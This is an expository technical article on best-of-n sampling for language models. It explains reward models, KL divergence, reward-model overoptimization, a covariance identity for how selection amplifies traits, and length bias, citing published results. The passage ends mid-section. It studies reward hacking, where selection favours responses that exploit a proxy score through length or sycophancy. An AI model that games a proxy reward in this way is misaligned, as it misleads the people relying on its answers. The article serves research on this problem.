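# What best-of-n selection amplifies as the sample pool grows

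## How best-of-n selection works

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. A program draws n responses to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user sees only the response with the highest score. The highest score rises as n grows because there are more responses to choose from. Quality usually rises too, at least at first. But the score is an imperfect measure of quality, so searching through many responses will also find some that score well for reasons other than quality.

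### Responses, comparisons and scores

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because the picks are random, the same prompt can give a different response on every run. Best-of-n selection draws n responses to the same prompt, and these are called the sample pool. The model that supplies them is called the base policy ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for anything that chooses actions).

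The scores come from a reward model, which developers train on preference comparisons. A person, or often another AI model, reads two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the main reason for collecting comparisons is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number, r.

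The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to the choices people make:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 percent probability of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response has a probability of 73 percent, and with a gap of 3 it has 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices in the data, by minimizing −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the comparisons.

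The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt would fit the data equally well. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that this constant can vary from prompt to prompt. If a response to one prompt scores 2 and a response to another scores 1, we therefore can't tell from the scores which response is better. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which only compares responses to the same prompt.

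### Four answers to a riddle

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) includes several responses from a small language model to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Suppose four of them form a sample pool. A reward model with 12 million parameters selects among them using its score, called the proxy score. A much larger reward model also scores them, but its score, called the gold score, plays no part in the selection.

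| Response (paraphrased, except the sponge) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Something full of holes, used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |

In best-of-4, the program sends the riddle to the base policy four times, each time from a fresh start. The small reward model gives each response a proxy score based on the riddle and the response. The program returns the response with the highest score and discards the rest. Here, it returns the remark about stirring liquid and discards the correct answer, the sponge.

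The winning margin is 0.42, which on the Bradley-Terry scale predicts that about 60 percent of judges would prefer the winner. Selection does not account for this uncertainty; it picks the highest-scoring response however small its lead.

Best-of-n selection maximizes a score called the proxy reward, which stands in for the response's actual quality, or true reward. The two differ because reward models are trained on a limited number of comparisons, people disagree about which response is better, and the "better" response in a pair may still be wrong. Reward models are imperfect even on familiar material. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters on human judgments of summaries, and the models agreed with held-out judgments 66 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

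Selection makes these errors matter more. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions. When many bidders estimate the value of an item, the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it. Similarly, the top-scoring response in a large pool is likely to have a score that overstates its quality.

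### Measuring the strength of selection

The KL divergence between the selected responses and the base policy is the usual measure of how far a given n shifts the output. To compute it, each response's probability of being returned by best-of-n is divided by its probability of being produced by the base policy in a single draw. The KL divergence is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the selected responses. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero at n = 1, where there is no selection.

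For best-of-n we can work it out from ranks alone. Give each response its reward quantile u, the share of the base policy's responses to the prompt that score no higher. The selected response lies at or below quantile u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. It follows that selection multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 4, the very best responses become four times as likely and a middling one becomes half as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives

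KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.00 for n = 60,000. Going from 64 samples to 60,000 takes nearly a thousand times as much computation but adds less than 7 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that no two draws tie, but with a finite set of possible responses, the same response can be drawn twice. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n gets, selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

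The formula is a good approximation when repeats are rare, which is roughly when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. This is usually safe to assume for long responses, but probably not for a riddle with a two-word answer.

### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how the true reward changes as selection gets stronger. Asking people would have taken an enormous number of judgments, so they replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and held back the rest for testing. They ran best-of-n with each proxy on a base policy of 1.2 billion parameters and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

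The proxy score kept climbing with n. The gold score climbed, levelled off and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimization. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast the gold reward rises at the start and β how quickly the rise wears off. (Reinforcement learning against the same proxies needed a different formula.) The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak.

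If the peak falls at n = 64 samples, the selected responses at n = 1,000 still have 87 percent of the best gain, and the gain does not vanish until n is nearly 900,000. Overoptimization by best-of-n can therefore be quite gradual, and someone who checks only whether the output still beats the base policy may not notice it until n is far past the peak.

The result is persuasive because the formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and still fit a later experiment that went up to n = 60,000. The constant β shrank smoothly as the proxy model grew. More training comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger base policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

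The weakness of this setup is that the gold model is itself only a model. In the riddle example, the response selected from 30,000 samples describes a pothole, and the gold model scores it 0.55, higher than the sponge response. The setup cannot detect errors that the gold model shares with its proxies, or any gap between what human judges mark as better and what they want.

However, more recent work shows the same pattern on problems with known answers, where correctness can be judged more reliably. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied one reward model to three language models' responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. As n grew, the score of the selected response kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for standard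 best-of-n on GSM8K.

Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the pattern is so common. They state that for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. This seems too strong, because the curve can turn several times if true quality changes direction several times among the top reward quantiles. If average quality rises with the quantile and then drops near the top, the curve can turn at most once, from rising to falling.

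### A whole curve from one pool

Measuring such a curve with fresh samples for every value of n would be very wasteful. The standard shortcut comes from an appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a question-answering model that searches the web. The shortcut is to draw one large pool of N responses per prompt and, for each smaller n, average the best-of-n result over every possible subset of n responses.

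The gold reward of best-of-n can be estimated from a pool of N responses without listing every subset of size n. If the pool is sorted from lowest to highest proxy score, the response in position i is the best in a subset containing it exactly when the other n − 1 responses all come from the i − 1 below it. It is therefore selected in a fraction C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n) of all subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each response's gold score by this fraction and adding up the results gives an unbiased estimate.

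The four answers to the riddle are enough to try it out. They contain six pairs, of which the stirring answer wins three, the sponge two and the pipe one. Doing the same for every n gives:

| n | Average proxy score of the winner | Average gold score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.65 | −0.15 |

The gold score peaks at n = 2 even in this tiny pool. We shouldn't read much into that, because the four responses are hand-picked and gold scores for a single prompt vary a lot. Gao and colleagues get smooth curves by averaging over many prompts.

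The estimate gets noisier as n approaches N. At n = N there is only one subset, and the estimate depends on a single response per prompt, so it helps to have a pool much larger than the largest n of interest. Repeated answers need a small correction. Schweisthal and colleagues count the subsets in which any copy of an answer wins and credit them to that answer. The same method works for any measurable property of a response. For example, replacing the gold score with word count gives the average length of the selected response at every n.

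In published work, a few dozen responses per prompt is an ordinary pool size and several hundred is large. Pools in the tens of thousands appear in research on overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 32 responses per prompt for dialogue and 64 for summaries, and *WebGPT* reports good predictions of human preference up to n = 64. Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 responses for each of 1,319 problems. Khalaf and colleagues scored 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts and, in a separate experiment, 60,000 responses to a single prompt.

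### Where developers use it

The most direct use of best-of-n is at inference, when a model answers a user. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe it as widely used this way. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which run extra computation on each query, often use related techniques.

Developers also use selection to make training data. In this procedure, usually called rejection sampling, they draw several responses per prompt, keep the best and train a model to imitate it. Lambert reports that successful implementations draw 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, but some developers draw fewer. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world agents, describes drawing four reasoning attempts per question and requiring the final answer to pass an automatic check. In *Learning Better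 Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), the scorer measures how much a piece of reasoning helps predict the right recommendation, and the developers keep the best candidate only if it helps at all. The trained model learns to reproduce whatever the selected responses had in common, so selection also affects the answers it gives later.

Researchers can also use best-of-n to test a reward model with little compute. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) generated 16 responses per prompt and used 113 reward models to select among them, across seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. A reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 test correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses it selected. They ran reinforcement learning with only 17 reward models, because each run requires training a language model. *Personalized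 RewardBench* (2026) also uses best-of-n to check whether its ranking of reward models matches their performance in practice.

### What a falling curve leaves out

Random error alone would not usually make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting for a higher proxy score then raises both the true reward and the noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of each gain in proxy score is, on average, a gain in true reward. The true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it keeps rising.

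They attribute the fall mainly to features that go along with quality in the training comparisons but may stop doing so among the extreme responses that strong selection finds. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This explanation is plausible, but their curves plot only scores, which don't show whether the selected responses were longer, more flattering, or more confident in tone. A trait can also grow from n = 2 onwards, while the true reward is still rising. A falling true reward shows that something has gone wrong, but not which traits the selected responses have gained or how fast each grows with n.

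## Why selection amplifies a trait

Best-of-n selection makes a trait more common when responses near the top of the reward ranking have it more often than the base policy's responses do overall. As n grows, the selected response tends to come from nearer the top. If we know how common the trait is at each reward quantile, we can calculate exactly how common it will be among selected responses for any n.

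### The covariance identity

Let g be the amount of a trait in a response. It can be a count, such as the number of words, or it can be 1 for responses that have some property and 0 for those that don't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a formula for how best-of-n changes the average of g on a given prompt:

change in the mean of g = n · Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

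U is the reward quantile of a response drawn from the base policy. Cov is the covariance over such draws, which is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together.

The proof is short. As the derivation of the KL divergence showed, selection multiplies the probability of a response at quantile U by n·Uⁿ⁻¹. Writing E for an average over the base policy, the mean of g among selected responses is therefore

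E[g · n·Uⁿ⁻¹]

The average of n·Uⁿ⁻¹ is 1 because the reweighted probabilities must add up to 1. Subtracting the base policy's mean E[g] from the best-of-n mean E[g · n·Uⁿ⁻¹] is therefore the same as subtracting E[g] · E[n·Uⁿ⁻¹], which leaves n times the covariance of g and Uⁿ⁻¹.

For n = 2 the change is 2·Cov(g, U), so it depends on the overall association between the trait and rank. As n grows, Uⁿ⁻¹ becomes tiny for all but the best responses. At quantile 0.9 it is 0.73 for n = 4 and 0.0013 for n = 64. In a large pool, the result therefore depends mainly on how common the trait is among the top-scoring responses.

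Evolutionary biologists use a similar formula, the Price equation, which measures selection on a trait by its covariance with reproductive success. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) extends it to cultural selection and to selection in physical systems. In best-of-n, the weight n·Uⁿ⁻¹ takes the place of reproductive success.

### Three traits that start at 20 percent

For a yes-or-no trait, let h(u) be the share of responses at reward quantile u that have it. The share among selected responses is the average of h under the same weight:

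selected share = ∫₀¹ h(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

Three invented traits are each present in 20 percent of the base policy's responses but relate differently to reward. The "steady" trait becomes gradually more common as reward rises, from 10 percent of the worst responses to 30 percent of the best. The "top-heavy" trait is rare in the lower half of the ranking and present in every response at the very top. The "near-top" trait is most common around reward quantile 0.8, where about half of responses have it, and is absent at the very top.

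| Trait | h(u) | Selected share | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.1 + 0.2u | 0.1 + 0.2n/(n + 1) | 20% | 26% | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| Top-heavy | u⁴ | n/(n + 4) | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |
| Near-top | 6u⁴(1 − u) | 6n/((n + 4)(n + 5)) | 20% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 0.6% |

The formulas in the third column come from elementary integrals. For the top-heavy trait, u⁴ times n·uⁿ⁻¹ is n·uⁿ⁺³, which integrates to n/(n + 4). The near-top trait gives 6n/(n + 4) − 6n/(n + 5), which simplifies to the expression in the table. The covariance identity gives the same numbers. For the top-heavy trait at n = 4, the average of g·U³ is 1/8 and the product of the averages is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the covariance is 0.075. Multiplying by n = 4 gives a gain of 30 percentage points, from 20 to 50 percent.

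As n grows, each share tends to h(1), the share of the very best responses that have the trait. This is 30 percent for the steady trait, 100 percent for the top-heavy one and zero for the near-top one. At n = 4, selection favors the near-top trait more than the steady one, but at n = 64 the order is reversed. So results from small pools may not predict even the direction of the effect in large ones.

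*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains such turns by the effect of adding one more sample. A new response changes the result only if it beats the best one so far, and the expected share then changes by h at the new winner's quantile minus h at the old one's. With n samples already drawn, the winner is most likely to jump across the quantile n/(n + 1). For n = 4 this is 0.8, where the near-top trait is most common. The trait's selected share stops growing at that point, staying at exactly one third from n = 4 to n = 5.

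The selected share provably cannot change direction more often than h does. If a trait never becomes less common as reward rises, its selected share never falls as n grows.

### What a small pool cannot reveal

Suppose two traits have the same h everywhere except in some top fraction δ of responses. Gui and colleagues show that their selected shares can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is the chance that a pool contains any response from that top fraction. If the traits differ only in the top 0.1 percent, the gap is at most 0.4 percentage points at n = 4 and 6 points at n = 64, but can reach 63 points at n = 1,000.

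They conclude that no pool can establish what will happen at values of n larger than the pool itself, and they advise against extending a rising curve past the data. That advice may be slightly too cautious in practice, since Gao and colleagues successfully extended a curve from 1,000 samples to 60,000. But they relied on a regularity in their data, and the identity doesn't imply that other traits or reward models will show it.

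Gui and colleagues examined how often the top of the ranking differs from the rest in one trait, correctness. They used a public collection of 32 responses per prompt, 13 learned reward models and five tasks with checkable answers, which gives 65 combinations of model and task. Correct answers were rarer in the top eighth of scores than overall in only six combinations, all involving the same set of programming problems. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 6 points by n = 32.

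A simpler measure, how often the reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, was nearly as good at predicting where a limit on n would help. So for correctness, in pools of this size, ranking accuracy is quite informative about the highest-scoring responses. I am wary of assuming the same for style, because reward models are meant to detect correctness but may favor a stylistic trait by accident. Also, 32 responses give little information about the top 1 percent.

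### Competition between two tails

Best-of-n can favor responses without a trait when n is small and responses with it when n is large, simply because the scores of responses with the trait are more spread out. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer in the pool and the highest-scoring wrong one. The same argument applies to any trait that a response either has or lacks.

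Suppose that scores in each group follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest of m draws from such a group is roughly

μ + σ√(2 log m)

When m is small, the group with the higher mean usually supplies the winner. The square root keeps growing as m grows, so the group with the larger σ eventually overtakes the other, however far behind it started. Going from one sample to two, a trait gains if a random response that has it outscores a random response that lacks it more than half the time. For Gaussian scores, this means having the higher mean. Whether a trait gains at small n therefore doesn't determine whether it wins at large n, so four curves are possible: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and a steady fall. Khalaf and colleagues list the same four shapes for the true reward.

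To estimate where one group overtakes the other, Yano and colleagues set the two maxima equal. If group A has the higher mean and group B the wider spread, this gives

n* = exp( (μ_A − μ_B)² / (2(σ_B − σ_A)²) )

In one reported case, a reward model called RAMO scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to the GSM8K mathematics problems. Correct answers have a mean score of −2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.70, and wrong answers have a mean of −4.0 and a standard deviation of 1.18. The means differ by 1.2 and the standard deviations by 0.48, so n* is about exp(3.08), or about 22.

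This number is only a rough scale, as Yano and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if 20 percent of responses have a trait and their scores follow the wrong answers' distribution, while the other responses' scores follow the correct answers' distribution, numerical integration shows the trait falling to about 8 percent of selected responses at n = 4. It returns to 20 percent near n = 200 and exceeds 50 percent only between n = 3,000 and n = 4,000.

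The formula's estimate is too low here for two reasons. The expression √(2 log m) overstates the maximum of a small sample. For 22 draws it gives 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but the true average is about 1.9. The formula also treats the groups as equally large. Yano and colleagues give a version that replaces n with the expected number of responses in each group, which puts the crossover near 600 for this example.

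In 71 percent of the problem instances examined, wrong answers' scores had a lower mean and a wider spread than correct answers' scores. The Gaussian theory predicts that accuracy will eventually collapse in all of these instances. Yet for the four reward models with fully tabulated results, accuracy averaged over all problems was still rising at n = 8,192, although it fell on a subset of problems. Many of the crossovers may occur at larger n. Another reason is probably that real scores are not Gaussian. In the GSM8K case, both groups have a longer tail of low scores than of high ones, so some of the extra spread among wrong answers is at the bottom of the ranking, where it has no effect on selection.

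A few exceptional responses can also reverse a trend. Shapira and colleagues construct an example for reinforcement learning that carries over easily to best-of-n. Suppose 20 percent of responses have a trait and all of them score 1. Of the responses without it, 99 percent score 0 and 1 percent score 10. Best-of-n selects a response with the trait whenever the pool contains at least one and no response that scores 10. This happens 57 percent of the time at n = 4, 86 percent at n = 16, 60 percent at n = 64 and almost never at n = 1,000. The reward tilt, which is the average score with the trait minus the average without it, is 0.9 in the trait's favor. It correctly predicts the early growth but not the later collapse.

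### Rare traits and universal ones

Best-of-n only returns responses sampled from the base policy, so it cannot produce a trait that the base policy never shows, however highly the reward model would score it. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that finding a rare behavior depends on its probability under the base policy and on the number of draws. If a fraction p of responses have the trait, a pool of n contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the share of selected responses with the trait cannot exceed this probability. A trait found in one response in 10,000 can appear in at most 0.6 percent of selected responses at n = 64 and 9.5 percent at n = 1,000.

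At the other extreme, a trait that every response already has cannot become more common. Both limits are visible when we write the covariance identity for a yes-or-no trait:

change in share = n · p(1 − p) · (average of Uⁿ⁻¹ with the trait − average of Uⁿ⁻¹ without it)

The product p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. If every response with the trait outscores every response without it, going from one sample to two raises the trait's frequency by 25 percentage points when it starts at 50 percent, but by only about 1 point when it starts at 1 or 99 percent. For the rare trait, that one point nearly doubles the frequency, so it matters whether a study reports growth in percentage points or as a ratio.

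How much selection can amplify a trait depends on the trait's base rate for each prompt. If a trait with an overall rate of 20 percent appears in a fifth of the responses to every prompt, selection can amplify it on all of them. If it appears in every response to a fifth of the prompts and in no responses to the rest, selection cannot change its rate at all. Shapira and colleagues make a related point about sycophancy, which is that if the base policy gives the same answer whatever the user believes, there is almost no variation for optimization to amplify.

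For traits that come in degrees, such as length, the equivalent limit is the range of the base policy's responses. The selected response can't be longer than the longest one in the pool, and if all responses to a prompt have the same length, selection leaves length unchanged.

### What the identity assumes and what it leaves open

The identity requires independent draws from a fixed base policy. It does not hold as it stands if the program prompts for responses that differ from earlier ones, or stops sampling once it finds a good score. It also requires a fixed scorer that scores each response regardless of what else is in the pool. A judge that compares responses with one another may not meet this requirement.

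The identity can also be wrong when draws tie. In the earlier example of a model with two equally likely outputs, suppose the trait is "is the better output". At n = 4 the identity gives a selected share of 138 percent, which is impossible. The correct share is 94 percent, the chance that at least one of four draws is the better output. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) gives the exact probability of selecting an output as Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ when different outputs never share a score. Here F is the probability that a draw scores no higher than that output, and F⁻ is the probability that a draw scores strictly lower. As with the KL formula, the error is usually negligible for long responses.

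The curve h has to come from data, usually the same kind of large pool used for the gold-score curves. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), for example, ranks 960 responses per prompt, gives tied responses their average rank, and divides each rank by 961 to estimate the response's quantile. Even this pool has only about ten responses per prompt in the top 1 percent, so estimating h reliably near the top requires many prompts.

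The result applies only to the base policy and scorer that produced it. Gui and colleagues demonstrated this by using one reward model to score the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems in two ways. When the model received both question and answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and showed no clear decline by n = 256. When it received only the answer, in a different chat format, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 points by n = 256. The missing question does not fully explain the fall, because accuracy showed no clear decline when the researchers masked the question but kept the original format.

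The identity also doesn't explain why a trait correlates with reward. If a reward model gives long answers higher scores and long answers contain more lists, selection will produce more lists even if lists themselves have no effect on the score. Finding out which trait affects the score requires an experiment that changes one trait and keeps the rest of the response the same.

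## Longer responses

Length is the easiest trait to measure and the most studied. Many reward models give longer responses higher scores, so best-of-n tends to return longer responses than the base policy usually produces. The effect varies a lot between reward models, and in some recent ones it has nearly disappeared or reversed.

### Where the bias comes from

People comparing two answers tend to pick the longer one. This is partly sensible, since a longer answer can include a step or warning that a shorter one leaves out. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) notes that AI judges have the same tendency, and that the longer answer is not necessarily better even when annotators choose it.

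The training data favors longer answers only modestly. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined three preference datasets and found that always guessing the longer answer would match 56 to 63 percent of the recorded choices. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, reported about 60 percent for a collection of 700,000 comparisons.

A reward model can turn this modest imbalance into a strong preference because length is much easier to recognize than correctness, which takes knowledge to judge. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in each comparison during training. For most comparisons, the gap stayed close to zero. When the gap was wide, the longer answer usually had the higher score. Most of the reward model's worst mistakes were high scores for long answers that the annotators had rejected.

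Balancing the data does not always remove the correlation between length and reward. The researchers removed comparisons until longer answers won and lost equally often at each difference in length. In two of the datasets, the correlation fell from well above 0.5 to slightly below zero. In the third, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so uneven data cannot fully explain it.

Limited model capacity may also make rewards depend more on length. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained model still implies a reward for each response, based on how much more likely training has made that response. Length explained more of this implied reward in a model with 1 billion parameters than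 in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that models with little capacity rely more on simple features.

### The 2023 experiments

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) traced the longer responses that reinforcement learning produces to the reward model, whose score rose strongly with length across 4,000 responses. Researchers had noticed the longer responses before 2023 but mostly dismissed them as a side effect of the training algorithm.

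Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from longer responses. They trained fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models at the time, in three settings. WebGPT has general questions with human judgments, Stack has technical questions with preferences inferred from upvotes, and RLCD has dialogues in which a language model was instructed to write both the better and the worse answers.

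| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation of length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate after PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Average length of the longest of 8 samples | 141 | 249 | 117 |
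| Win rate of the longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

To find the share due to length, they sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. Any gain inside a bin must come from something other than length. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from length. The share was lower on Stack, partly because responses there were already close to the maximum length before training and had little room to grow.

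They then replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The reward is highest when the response is exactly L tokens long, with L set between 120 and 250 depending on the dataset. Policies trained on this formula beat the original model about as often as policies trained on the real reward model. However, the judges were AI models simulating human annotators, and they may have had a length bias of their own.

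The longest-of-8 rows are the closest thing in the paper to a best-of-n result. They show best-of-8 selection with length itself as the score, which gives the highest average length best-of-8 could produce with any reward model. On WebGPT, that maximum was 141 tokens, while PPO reached 230. Best-of-8 with the real reward model would have fallen short of the maximum. If length rises linearly with reward, a correlation of 0.72 implies about 72 percent of the maximum gain, or an average of roughly 130 tokens.

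Reinforcement learning has no such limit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that responses from a PPO-trained model grew until they approached the model's maximum generation length.

### Length measured at different values of n

Few published studies measure response length under best-of-n, and none seem to go beyond n = 64. The most useful measurements come from Liu and colleagues, who selected among responses from Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter chat model. Their prompts came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares each response with one from GPT-4. They selected responses with a standard reward model and with a "robust" one, which was trained on extra examples meant to stop it from relying on features such as length and formatting.

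| Reward model | n | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 3,072 | 50.1% | 36.9% |
| Standard | 64 | 2,992 | 57.6% | 40.5% |
| Robust | 8 | 1,770 | 53.2% | 47.7% |
| Robust | 64 | 1,770 | 63.0% | 62.8% |

Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 64 did not make the selected responses longer, even though it more than doubled the KL divergence. With the standard reward model, they became slightly shorter. The choice of reward model affected length far more, with a difference of about 1,300 characters at n = 8.

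One possible explanation is that length rises with reward through most of the ranking and then levels off near the top, so that most of the increase in length happens by n = 8. The data can't confirm this, because Liu and colleagues do not give the average length at n = 1. Their reward models also compare responses in pairs instead of scoring each one separately, so the covariance identity may not apply exactly.

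Two other works report small effects in small pools. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a method for making training data, used a reward model to choose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen responses averaged 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5 percent. The difference in length between the chosen responses and an average response must be smaller. The longest response won 31 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

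*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that best-of-8 barely changed the average length of responses to single-turn dialogue prompts, even though the selected responses usually beat the base policy's. Other training methods changed length more at similar win rates.

These results don't show what happens to length at n = 200, let alone n = 1,000. Counting the words in an existing large pool, such as the one Schweisthal and colleagues stored, would be an easy way to find out. Their mathematics solutions may not be typical, though, so a pool of responses to open-ended questions would be more informative.

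### Reward models of 2025 and 2026

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured length bias in five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, released in 2025, one is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is DeBERTa, an older model from 2023.

They computed the correlation between length and reward in two ways. The pooled correlation is the Spearman rank correlation across all responses to all prompts in RewardBench 2. For the within-prompt correlation, they used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, to generate 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 GSM8K problems. They then computed the Pearson correlation for each prompt separately and averaged the results.

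| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Length bias still appears substantial in the pooled correlations but small in the within-prompt correlations. Differences between the datasets are not the main reason for this gap, because on the same AlpacaEval responses, the average size of the correlation was 0.32 when pooled and 0.10 within prompts.

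Best-of-n chooses among responses to a single prompt, so the correlation between length and score that matters is the one within each prompt. Whether prompts that call for long answers also get higher scores doesn't affect which response it chooses.

If scores and lengths are roughly Gaussian, a within-prompt correlation of 0.13 between them would make the best-of-64 winner only about 0.3 standard deviations longer than average. With the correlation of 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT, the winner would be about 1.7 standard deviations longer.

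Reward models have improved since 2023, but some of the difference from the earlier results probably comes from the prompts and the base policy. DeBERTa is a 2023 model with a strong pooled length bias, yet its within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval is just 0.17. An average near zero can also hide prompts where length matters a lot in either direction, and a correlation over all 64 responses may not hold among the highest-ranked responses.

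New reward models can still have a strong length bias if their developers don't counter it. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained a standard 2-billion-parameter reward model on 40,000 comparisons as a baseline. Its scores had a pooled correlation of 0.49 with length on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test in which the worse answers are deliberately longer and better formatted. Their method, which pushes the model to base its score on fewer features, reduced the correlation to 0.12.

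### Is a longer answer a better answer?

None of these correlations shows that reward models are scoring answers incorrectly. If longer answers are more informative, a good reward model should score them higher. To tell useful detail from padding, a study has to change the length of an answer while keeping its content the same.

Fein and colleagues did this with GSM8K problems. They had a language model write a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then asked it to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length with the same answer, which gave an average of 477 words. They checked how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

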